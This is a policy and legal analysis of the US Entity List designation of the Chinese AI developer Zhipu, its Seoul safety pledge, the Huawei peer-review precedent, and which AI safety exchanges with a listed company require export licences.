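# US Entity List designation of Chinese AI developers and its effect on safety contacts and pledges

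## The Entity List and the Seoul safety commitments

The Entity List is the main US export blacklist, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Nobody may send goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to the foreign organisations on it without a licence. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises about severe risks by companies that build highly capable AI models. Britain and South Korea announced them at a summit in May 2024. The list and the commitments are not formally linked, but both apply to one company, Zhipu, a Beijing developer of AI models that signed the commitments in May 2024 and was added to the Entity List in January 2025.

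That overlap raises the question of whether a listing cuts a company off from safety researchers and officials in the West, and if so, whether the law forbids contact or people avoid it out of caution. A Chinese developer that expects to be blacklisted anyway may also see little point in signing an international pledge. Both issues depend on what the Entity List and the Seoul commitments require, and of whom.

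### How the Entity List works

Congress gave the list its present legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department regulate exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and keep a list of foreign persons whom the government considers a threat to national security and foreign policy. BIS can add names by final rule without advance notice or a public comment period, as it explained in the Federal Register (2025) when it listed Zhipu. That rule took effect on the day it was published.

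The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the test for adding a name. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials must be able to state the facts, but the bar is still modest because those facts need only support a reasonable belief, and the belief can concern what an organisation might do later.

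BIS gives examples of such activities: supporting terrorists, strengthening the military of a state that sponsors terrorism, supplying conventional weapons, obstructing an end-use check (an inspection to see where exported goods ended up), and conduct that risks a breach of the export rules. The foreign policy interests include protecting human rights. An organisation can pose a risk through circumstances outside its control, for instance when its government will not let inspectors in. The activity does not have to involve American goods, a principle BIS set out in an August 2008 rule reproduced by GovInfo. None of the examples concerns AI, but the list is not exhaustive. Zhipu was listed under the general wording, on a finding that its research advanced China's military modernisation.

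The criteria for adding or removing a name do not include a company's record on AI safety. BIS may take an organisation off the list if it has stopped the relevant activity and is unlikely to resume it, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. A developer could publish an excellent account of how it tests its models without weakening the case against it, since an army can use a well-tested model too. However, "foreign policy interests" is a broad phrase, and officials have been open about using the list for leverage. In BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, then the head of the agency, called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior". He was referring to penalties for helping the Chinese military and rewards for working with the United States. Officials could presumably reward safety cooperation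 too, though no provision requires them to.

The End-User Review Committee decides on changes to the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy have seats, and Treasury joins where appropriate. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a change, and the committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. Adding a name takes a majority, which is three votes when only the four permanent departments vote. Removing or modifying an entry takes a unanimous vote, so any voting department can block it.

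A single department can block a removal in the committee, but a department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. Neither of the two higher bodies needs unanimity. A President who wants a removal can get one over a department's objection, which matters for any company whose listing becomes a subject of talks between Washington and Beijing.

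A listed organisation can itself request removal by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons. The agencies vote on the request under the same rules and timetable. The reply must give the decision and state that it is final. BIS does not commit to explaining the decision, and the organisation cannot use the usual appeal procedure under the export rules. The committee also regularly reviews the list to check whether the grounds for each entry still hold. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulation current to August 2026, has the same voting rules.

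A listing imposes duties on those who deal with the listed organisation. Ordinarily, whether an exporter needs a licence depends largely on the item and its destination, and many everyday products need none. When a listed organisation is a party to the transaction, its involvement alone can make a licence necessary. The scope varies by entry, and Zhipu's covers all items subject to the EAR, meaning all goods, software and technology within reach of US export rules, however ordinary. Published information generally falls outside those rules. Zhipu's entry also carries a presumption of denial, which means BIS will refuse a licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. Exporters dealing with listed organisations also lose almost all the standing exemptions they can often use instead of a licence. BIS keeps a narrow one for the safety of civil aircraft, but only for listed Indian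 and Pakistani organisations.

For now, a listing applies only to the legal entities it names. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which would extend a listing to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended it under a trade truce with China. The latest extension of the suspension runs through January 10, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). While the rule is suspended, an unlisted subsidiary with its own legal personality is not covered by its parent's listing, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains.

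These provisions control items. They don't forbid anyone to talk to a listed company, share a stage with it or read its papers. But technology counts as an item, and an engineer can hand it over in a conversation or an e-mail, so what people share with a listed company matters more than whether they have contact with it.

### Two lists that are easily confused with it

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, which BIS mentions alongside the Entity List in a rule reproduced in vLex's *Export Administration Regulations*. Treasury's list is much harsher, because it freezes a target's property within US reach and bars Americans from almost all dealings with the target, including payments. An American institute that paid a Chinese laboratory on that list for a joint safety study would face legal trouble for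 the payment alone. The Entity List freezes no property and does not by itself stop anyone from paying a listed company, so the institute would instead have to worry about what it sent the laboratory.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies directly affects Pentagon purchasing. From 30 June 2026, the department generally may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies or those they control. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026) expects little immediate impact, given the kind of companies involved. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains that Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish the list every year until the end of 2030. The June 2026 edition added 65 names and dropped 10, bringing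 the total to 188, according to Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models, joined the list that month, but the designation did not impose an export licence requirement on them.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. On its opening day the hosts announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Others signed later, and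 the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows additions as late as 7 February 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The commitments apply to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Signatories promise to assess the risks of such models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They should consider results from outside evaluators as well as their own, as appropriate.

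They also promise to set thresholds, points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. A threshold might be a capability of the model or an estimate of risk. The company must explain how it chose each one, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models come. It must also say in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The strongest promise is that the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold.

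Signatories were to publish all of this in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out the risks a company tests for, its thresholds and its planned responses. Signatories also affirmed some current good practices, including internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), work towards information sharing, and protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model).

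The promises are voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector, no penalty, and no procedure for expelling a signatory. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so its promise to halt can be no stricter than its own framework. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government announcement but said regulation would have to accompany them.

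The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information from the public if releasing it would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Companies should still share the fuller version with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". AGORA's copy defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. Zhipu could choose to trust a foreign institute as well, but it could keep all eight promises without sharing anything privately with anyone in Washington or London. Only the published framework has to reach foreigners. A listing therefore does not make the commitments impossible to honour, and if a signatory falls silent after being listed, there must be some other explanation.

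The Chinese government made no promise at Seoul to match Zhipu's. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a statement about developing shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories, though it records that Chinese officials attended in person and took part in that day's discussions. The Independent reported that China did not sign.

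China had no part in the leaders' session the day before, either. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the hosts invited it only to the ministerial meeting. At the leaders' session, ten countries and the EU affirmed cooperation on AI safety science in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Zhipu thus signed alongside Western companies while its government was not a party to the parallel agreements between states. If Zhipu later needed a government to defend its place in safety work abroad, Beijing could not cite a Seoul statement that it had joined.

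### Four kinds of safety engagement

Safety engagement here means contact across borders about AI safety. It comes in four kinds, and a listing bears on them unequally.

A pledge like those made at Seoul is a public promise made in front of foreign governments and competitors. Signing one transfers nothing to the signatory, so export rules do not apply. But once a company is on the Entity List, the hosts may stop inviting it, or it may no longer see a reason to attend.

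Attending a summit, expert dialogue, workshop or private call between safety staff does not require an export licence. An American participant might need one to explain unpublished technical methods to a listed company's engineers, and a host worried about this can withdraw the company's invitation before any such discussion takes place.

Document exchanges cover safety frameworks, test results, incident reports and evaluation methods, and their direction matters. A Chinese company that sends its framework to a reader in California receives nothing from the United States, but an American laboratory that sends an unpublished testing manual to a Chinese company has to check whether the manual is subject to the EAR.

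Joint research or testing is the most exposed form of engagement, because people who work together exchange code, tools and technical help, and some of it will go to the listed company. This category should include only work in which the developer takes part. Many Chinese developers release open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, and outside laboratories commonly test these models without contacting the company instead. Such tests may yield good evidence about a model's safety, but they do not count as engagement.

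## Zhipu: from the Seoul pledge to the January 2025 listing

### A Tsinghua company with few Western contacts

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began work on GLM, the design behind its language models, in 2020 and released GLM-130B, an open-weight model for Chinese and English, in 2022. It followed with the chatbot model ChatGLM in 2023 and GLM-4 in 2024. This account comes from a company statement that Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces in full. Zhipu sells its models to businesses through an online platform and offers consumers an assistant called Zhipu Qingyan.

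Zhipu's investors include Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral in January 2025, Zhipu was valued at close to $3 billion in 2024 and raised about $410 million that December. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, placed it third by market share among China's suppliers of language models to businesses.

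Zhipu's best-documented contact with Western safety researchers before 2025 was at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the participants.

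Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the Beijing dialogue's closing statement, which set out five red lines for AI: replicating or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving people. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, found his signature notable because he had not previously expressed major concerns about such risks. It added that the statement did not commit his company to any concrete measures. FAR.AI's list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows Zhang signing only the Beijing statement, not those from the meetings near Oxford and in Venice. He could have attended those meetings without signing, but the visible record places him at only one dialogue, in Zhipu's home city.

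Ten weeks later, on 21 May 2024, Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. According to Singer, the drafters had approached Chinese companies before the summit because a pledge without them would have limited value. Only Zhipu signed, though Singer cautions that the others did not necessarily lack interest. Zhipu's signature also doesn't prove that its executives met anyone in Seoul. The leaders' session that day was virtual, according to South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft*, and a company could sign remotely.

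In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. Singer counts 16 of them as new to such pledges, which implies that Zhipu was the 17th and had now signed both the Seoul pledge and the domestic one. BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List the following month.

### What BIS wrote in the rule

BIS issued the rule on 15 January 2025, and it took effect the next day, four days before Joe Biden left office. Bloomberg called the rule another last-minute measure by the outgoing administration.

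The rule names ten Zhipu companies, six in Beijing and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The parent company is listed as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, with "Zhipu AI" as an alias. Three of the others (Beijing Lingxin, Beijing Yuanyin and Nanjing Zhihu) do not have Zhipu in their names, so an exporter who searched only for the brand would miss them. Exporters need a licence to supply any of the ten with any item subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. Some shipments already on their way on 16 January could still arrive under the old terms until 18 February.

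BIS states in the Federal Register that all ten advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", and gives no other reason. The word "integration" suggests that somebody is building Zhipu's work into military systems. But BIS doesn't identify the systems, the army units that use them or any contract, or say whether Zhipu supplied the technology or the army took it from published research.

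BIS gave more specific reasons for listing other companies that day than for Zhipu, where it stated only a conclusion. It says that the eleventh Chinese company in the rule, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, is co-developing lithography technology (used to print circuits on chips) for advanced chip factories. A companion rule added 16 more companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. Many of them had links to the chip designer Sophgo. In that rule, also in the Federal Register (2025), BIS cites their supplies to Chinese public security bodies and a risk that they would divert goods to Huawei, the telecommunications company already on the list.

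In its reasons for listing Zhipu, BIS did not mention how the company tests its models or the pledge it had signed eight months earlier. Neither is a criterion for listing, so the omission doesn't show whether officials considered them.

The ten Zhipu entries don't carry the "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made outside the United States with American technology. Geopolitechs wrote in early commentary that Zhipu had received it, but BIS applied it to companies in the companion rule. A foreign manufacturer therefore has more freedom to deal with Zhipu than it would under that designation, although other US provisions still cover some foreign products.

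### How strong is the evidence of military ties?

BIS does not have to publish the facts behind a listing, so outsiders cannot check its finding on Zhipu. The finding still deserves some weight because officials from several departments voted on it and may have seen classified material.

Procurement records could provide independent evidence. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese army published between January 2023 and December 2024. It identifies 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract. State-owned companies and research institutions with old army ties were still the leading suppliers, but with so many winners, it would hardly be surprising if a prominent AI developer were among them.

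That point is about Chinese organisations in general. Supporting the finding on Zhipu would require a notice that names one of its companies and describes the work. BIS cites no such notice in the rule, and Bloomberg's report on the listing mentions none. A missing notice would not clear Zhipu, since the army need not publish every contract and a supplier can work through an intermediary. CSET also closely studied only the 338 organisations with two or more contracts, so a company with one would have received little attention.

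Because GLM-130B's weights are open, an army laboratory can use the model without any contact with Zhipu. If such use were enough to count as advancing military modernisation, the same reasoning would apply to every Chinese developer that publishes a capable model, and to many Western ones. BIS's wording is broad enough to include such use, though nothing in the rule shows that the committee relied on such use.

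Zhipu's ties to the Chinese state are easier to document. It came out of a leading state university, and on 2 March 2024 the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, visited it, AI Safety in China reported. He also visited Baidu, the start-up Baichuan and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and such a tour suggests industrial policy more than military work. The Pentagon added Tencent, a Zhipu investor, to its Chinese military companies list a week before BIS listed Zhipu, but that is little evidence of what Zhipu itself sells, or to whom.

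Taiwan also restricts exports to Zhipu. OpenSanctions' *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd* shows the company on Taiwan's list of buyers whose use of sensitive goods causes concern. The entry gives no reasons for the listing. Taiwanese officials may have followed Washington rather than reached their own view, so the listing may not corroborate the US decision.

In a short statement dated 15 January 2025, Zhipu strongly opposed the decision, which it said "lacks factual basis". It described its models, its platform and its tens of millions of Chinese users, and promised to keep taking part in global AI development while "adhering to the highest safety standards". The statement does not contain the word "military". Zhipu rejected the decision as a whole but did not deny having army customers, and it gave no account of its government work that a reader could compare with BIS's finding.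 It also did not mention the Seoul commitments, an obvious thing to cite if it believed that signing them should have counted in its favour.

The public case that Zhipu has military ties rests mostly on an official finding, issued without published evidence, which has been met with a general denial. The ties are plausible, and readers who trust the interagency process will probably accept them, but there is little other public evidence by which to judge the claim.

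### What the listing added to the existing chip controls

Zhipu also claimed that the listing would not materially affect its business, because it had all the core technology for large models. Zhipu relied on investors' money, so it had good reason to say this. The prediction was still fair in one respect, since Zhipu had already lost unrestricted access to the American product it needed most.

*AI 管制前沿*, by 段, 蒋 and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that BIS has restricted China's access to advanced AI computing as a whole since 2022. Those rules depend on a chip's performance and destination, so even before the listing a supplier needed a licence to send Nvidia's best processors to Zhipu or any other Chinese developer. BIS also tightened the chip rules on the day it listed Zhipu, as it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors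 to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*.

The listing therefore mattered most for less sensitive items: ordinary servers and components, commercial software, laboratory instruments and unpublished technical know-how. Suppliers could send Zhipu many of these without a licence until 16 January 2025.

Some material that safety researchers exchange, such as unpublished tools for testing models, can fall into this group. The listing added little to existing restrictions on chip purchases, but it created a new legal obstacle to joint technical work on safety.

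Zhipu's place on the Entity List also cut off a source of capital. A separate US rule on outbound investment, in effect since January 2025, would have let Americans invest in Zhipu after notifying the Treasury. Because Zhipu was on the Entity List, the rule instead barred them from buying shares that were not yet publicly traded. In December 2025, as it prepared its Hong Kong share offering under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, the company announced that nobody could offer or sell the shares to US persons as the rule defines them. The prohibition eased once trading began in January 2026, because the rule exempts publicly traded shares.

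After it was added to the Entity List, Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion in a Hong Kong initial public offering, as the law firm Linklaters (2026) announced. The offering valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). That was more than twice the valuation Bloomberg had reported at the time of the Entity List designation. In July 2026 Zhipu sold a further US$4 billion of new shares. London-based Linklaters acted as its Hong Kong and US counsel on both occasions, so at least one major Western firm did not treat the designation as a reason to refuse Zhipu's business.

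The company's operations grew too. GF Securities' *智谱（02513.HK）* (2026), a Chinese broker's report, gives revenue of 310 million yuan for 2024 and 190 million for the first half of 2025. In those six months, Zhipu spent 1.15 billion yuan on computing services, more than 70 percent of its research budget. It had spent about 20 million on them in all of 2022.

These figures show that the listing didn't cripple Zhipu, but they don't rule out lesser harm. Nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the listing, and rapidly rising Chinese demand for language models could hide a considerable loss. The spending on computing may also partly reflect higher prices or less efficient chips. Still, if the aim was to stop Zhipu from building large models, the listing had not achieved it a year and a half later.

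### Was the listing a mistake for safety?

Defenders of the listing can argue that a safety pledge should not exempt a military supplier. The agencies on the End-User Review Committee acted on that principle, whether or not they stated it. The commitments Zhipu made at Seoul did not cover military customers, so a company could keep all of them while selling to the Chinese military.

Members of the House Select Committee on China (2025) apply a similar test to the Pentagon's list, based on whether a company helps the Chinese army. In a letter of 18 December 2025, they urged the Pentagon to add firms that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, and named large AI models as one of the sectors concerned.

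There is also a practical argument for ignoring pledges when deciding which companies to list. Signing the Seoul commitments is easy. If a signature protected a company from export controls, the companies with the most to fear from a listing would have the strongest reason to sign. Many firms would then sign for protection, and a signature would no longer be evidence of interest in safety.

All of this assumes that Zhipu is a military supplier. If BIS was wrong, or if it counted the army's use of freely downloadable models as military supply, the United States penalised a company that had done what Western governments asked of it in Seoul. The listing would also have achieved little, since the chip controls were already in place.

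The opposing argument is that by listing the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, Washington showed other Chinese companies that signing brings no benefit. It is hard to find a named author who makes this case in full. Geopolitechs comes close. It notes that Zhipu was both the first Chinese company to sign the commitments publicly and the first Chinese developer of large language models on the Entity List, but it doesn't criticise the listing on safety grounds. The day after the rule took effect, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would damage business confidence and international cooperation. It also called Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government "double-edged".

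Singer, one of the closest observers of Chinese safety pledges, thought the Seoul commitments were of limited use without Chinese developers, and hoped more of them would sign at the Paris summit in February 2025. His article came out twelve days after the listing took effect but doesn't mention it, perhaps because he thought it irrelevant to other companies' decisions or because the news came too late for the piece.

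The listing cannot explain why other Chinese developers stayed out of the Seoul commitments in May 2024, because BIS did not act against Zhipu until eight months later. It could have discouraged only developers that were still deciding whether to join in January 2025 or later.

Chinese executives may not have learned much from the listing. They had known since 2022 that US chip controls applied to them however carefully they tested their models, so they already had little reason to hope that a safety pledge would bring relief from export controls. Companies also sign pledges for other reasons, such as their reputation with foreign customers or their standing among researchers, and the listing affects those only if foreigners begin to avoid the company.

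Zhipu's listing could still lead cautious executives at other Chinese AI companies to conclude that publicity abroad is dangerous. In January 2025, Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and was on the Entity List, while rivals such as DeepSeek had not signed and were not listed. This contrast is not evidence that signing caused the listing, and BIS gave a different reason. But BIS had published nothing specific about Zhipu that would let other companies see how their own conduct differed.

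The safety objection is stronger against the terms of the listing than against the decision to list. BIS can vary the terms by entry, and in the same rule it kept a presumption of approval for ordinary items going to certain Indian nuclear facilities. It could have promised case-by-case review for tools and manuals used to test Zhipu's models for severe risks, and kept the presumption of denial for everything else. Such an exception would need careful limits, since a manual for testing whether a model can help design a weapon may also help a weapons designer. With those limits, it would have harmed American security very little and shown other Chinese developers that Washington still wanted to work with them on safety.

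## Huawei: what may still be shared with a listed company

How much a listing obstructs joint safety work depends on what counts as giving technology to a listed company. Scientists argued over this question in 2019, after BIS listed the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and an engineering society stopped Huawei's staff from reviewing papers.

### IEEE bars Huawei's reviewers and lets them back

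BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society incorporated in New York, issued guidance on listed organisations on 22 May. An email told the editors-in-chief of its journals to exclude Huawei employees from peer review. Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* reports that a screenshot of the email spread on Chinese social media and that IEEE confirmed the ban on 29 May.

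The next day the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. IEEE lifted the ban on Sunday 2 June. Synced's *IEEE Reverses Huawei Paper Review Restrictions* (2019) reports that IEEE had received the clarification it requested from the Commerce Department. The department said export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees peer review process*. In a statement quoted in *No ban*, IEEE attributed its first approach "solely" to a "desire to protect our volunteers and our members from legal risk".

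The fear was understandable, because violating the export rules, even by email or in conversation, can lead to large fines or prison, as IEEE (2019) pointed out in its statement of 2 June. Reviewers see a manuscript before the public does, so sending one to a Huawei engineer could look like exporting unpublished technology without a licence.

IEEE's new guidance allowed employees of listed companies to do nearly everything a member would normally do. They could submit papers, review and edit them, speak at conferences open to the public, and sit on committees that dealt with governance or logistics. They could order an IEEE coffee mug if it was shipped to their home address, but could join an email list for technical discussion only if the list was open or had a public archive. IEEE gave no guidance on private conversations and told members to consult a lawyer.

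The guidance applied to the staff of every listed organisation and to individuals directly funded by such an organisation. By the same reasoning, a Zhipu engineer could review a paper for an IEEE journal today.

### The rules behind the reversal

IEEE could have found most of its answer in the export rules. BIS had adopted the two main provisions in June 2016, almost three years before it listed Huawei.

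Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology and software fall outside the EAR once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. They can be made available through a subscription open to anyone, a public library, a public website or unlimited distribution at a conference generally open to interested members of the public. Some encryption software and certain files used to make firearms are exceptions.

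The same section also covers some material that is not yet public. An author may share a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that they intend to make public if a journal or conference accepts it. The permitted recipients include co-authors, editors and reviewers, "domestic or foreign", as well as researchers doing fundamental research and organisers of open conferences. A Huawei engineer reviewing a journal paper receives this kind of manuscript, and the section makes no exception for reviewers at listed companies.

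The other provision, section 734.8, concerns fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Technology from such work is outside the EAR if it is intended for publication. This exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information. But if a company decides to keep a result secret, the EAR generally covers it.

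The exclusion for fundamental research covers a project's results but not all of its inputs. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) says that the Entity List does not restrict the results of a joint project with a listed university if the project stays within fundamental research, but that the "input data" might still be subject to the EAR. This matters a great deal for safety work, because a test's questions, its scoring code and the instructions for running it are all inputs.

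A conversation needs a licence only if it transfers something subject to the EAR. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of either. Broadly, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* confirms that information outside that definition is not subject to the EAR. An American official therefore needs no licence to ask Zhipu why it signed the Seoul commitments, or to argue with it about which risks are intolerable.

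BIS also applies a listed company's licence requirements to its employees, wherever they are, so an exporter can't avoid the requirements by sending a file to an engineer's personal address. BIS does not extend a listed university's licence requirements to its students, but it treats their enrolment as a warning sign.

### Standards meetings

Companies that write technical standards had a harder problem than IEEE, because their engineers exchange unpublished details in meetings with rival firms long before a standard is published, for example on how phones should connect to a network. Huawei took part in many of the same discussions as American companies.

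BIS dealt with this in stages, as it describes in the Federal Register (2024). On 22 May 2019, the day IEEE issued its first guidance, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep working with Huawei on 5G mobile standards, among other things. It later extended the licence until August 2020. In June 2020, BIS adopted a longer-lasting rule that allowed companies to release limited, low-level technology and software to Huawei and its listed affiliates within a standards organisation.

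That rule did not cover other listed companies, so an American engineer could not rely on it when one of them was present. Companies also complained that its definitions were too uncertain. According to BIS, American firms stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, partly because listed companies other than Huawei were members. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

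Some of this silence was required by law. A company that withheld unpublished technology from a listed firm not covered by the 2020 rule may simply have been obeying the law. Others over-complied, meaning that they refused dealings the law permits. One organisation told BIS that, unless the agency widened the permission, its lawyers would probably bar it from any meeting that a listed company might attend, whatever the agenda.

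In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to every organisation listed under section 744.11, the general provision that it later used for Zhipu. It also replaced the focus on recognised standards organisations with a definition of "standards-related activity". The extension did not cover more than 400 organisations that BIS had added since June 2020 with licence requirements that referred to other provisions. American companies therefore still had to check who else was taking part and under which provision the government had restricted them.

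In July 2024 BIS removed qualifying standards work from the EAR, so the recipient's identity no longer matters under those rules. Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards-related activity exemptions* (2024) describes the change as covering all parties on the Entity List. The new section 734.10 has two conditions. The technology or software must be of a less sensitive kind: EAR99 (items subject to the EAR but not on its detailed control list), items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or certain encryption material. The activity must also concern a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish. The exclusion was still in the regulations in April 2026.

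BIS defines a standard broadly enough that a document on testing AI models could qualify. If American and Chinese developers were drafting a public standard for measuring whether a model helps with cyberattacks, they could probably exchange ordinary unpublished test code for that purpose. The work could continue after publication, because the definition of standards work includes applying a standard and checking whether a product conforms to it. One group that commented on the rules described private events where competitors test whether their unreleased products work together. BIS agreed with most of the comments on the definition and clarified that work on an already published standard counts.

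A private exchange about a dangerous new capability, unconnected to any standard, falls outside the exclusion even if the participants call it a standards meeting. Some commenters had asked BIS to cover general information-sharing among members of standards bodies, and one warned that restrictions were keeping urgent news about cyber incidents from its organisation. The final definition covers the development, adoption and application of standards, but does not mention general discussion of emerging threats.

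BIS justified the change on the ground that losing US influence over standards threatened national security far more than a limited release of low-level technology to listed companies did. The same reasoning could support a narrow exception for safety work, though BIS did not consider AI safety in the 2024 rule.

### Five exchanges with a listed AI developer

For an American institution that wants to work with Zhipu, the main legal question is whether an item is subject to the EAR, because Zhipu's entry covers every item that is and BIS would probably refuse a licence. The provisions on publication, research and release do not mention AI safety tests, so lawyers have to apply general wording to these tests and could reach different answers in several cases.

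#### Discussing a published paper

Under section 734.7, an American researcher can explain a published paper to Zhipu's engineers without a licence. This applies both at a conference and on a private call, as long as the researcher discusses only public information.

Follow-up questions are harder to judge. An engineer at Zhipu might ask how the authors prevented a training failure that the paper mentions only briefly. If the answer comes from fundamental research and the authors are free to publish it, section 734.8 should cover it. If their employer keeps it as a trade secret, telling Zhipu would probably require a licence. A university researcher could therefore be free to give an answer that an engineer at a commercial laboratory could not legally give without a licence.

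Section 734.8 covers results that are "intended to be published", and it treats results as meeting that test to the extent that researchers are free to publish them. That wording favours a researcher who could publish an answer but has no plan to, though a cautious university lawyer might still ask for a draft paper or a written plan to publish.

#### Sending an unpublished test set

The publication rule fits safety work worst in the case of test sets. Developers often keep test questions secret because a model that has seen them during training can score well without having the ability the test measures. Publishing the questions would remove the legal problem but could ruin the test.

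If the institution plans to publish the set later, it may still be able to share it. Section 734.7 mentions computer-readable datasets sent to researchers conducting fundamental research, provided that the sender intends to make them public if they are accepted for publication. The institution would need to show that Zhipu's staff were doing fundamental research, which could be difficult if they were checking a commercial model before release and kept their results confidential.

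A test set that must stay secret permanently does not qualify. The institution would need a licence to share it if it contains technology or software subject to the EAR. The code that runs and scores the test is the clearest case, because it is software. Lawyers could disagree about the questions themselves, since a list of general-knowledge questions may contain no information needed to develop, produce or use anything. Model answers on how to make a dangerous pathogen would contain such information, and other controls might apply to them even if the recipient were not listed.

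Sending test instructions in stages would not help if each stage contained controlled technology. A better approach might be to give Zhipu a published sample with public scoring code and keep the secret questions for outside testers. Zhipu could then check its methods, though it couldn't run the full test itself.

#### Giving access to a closed model through an interface

An American developer might let Zhipu's staff send questions to its model over the internet so that the two companies can compare safeguards. The developer probably needs no Entity List licence for ordinary use, because the model's weights and source code stay on the developer's servers and Zhipu receives only answers. The licence requirement depends on whether the access exports or releases software or technology. In its FAQs, BIS refers to services as an activity that can fall outside the EAR.

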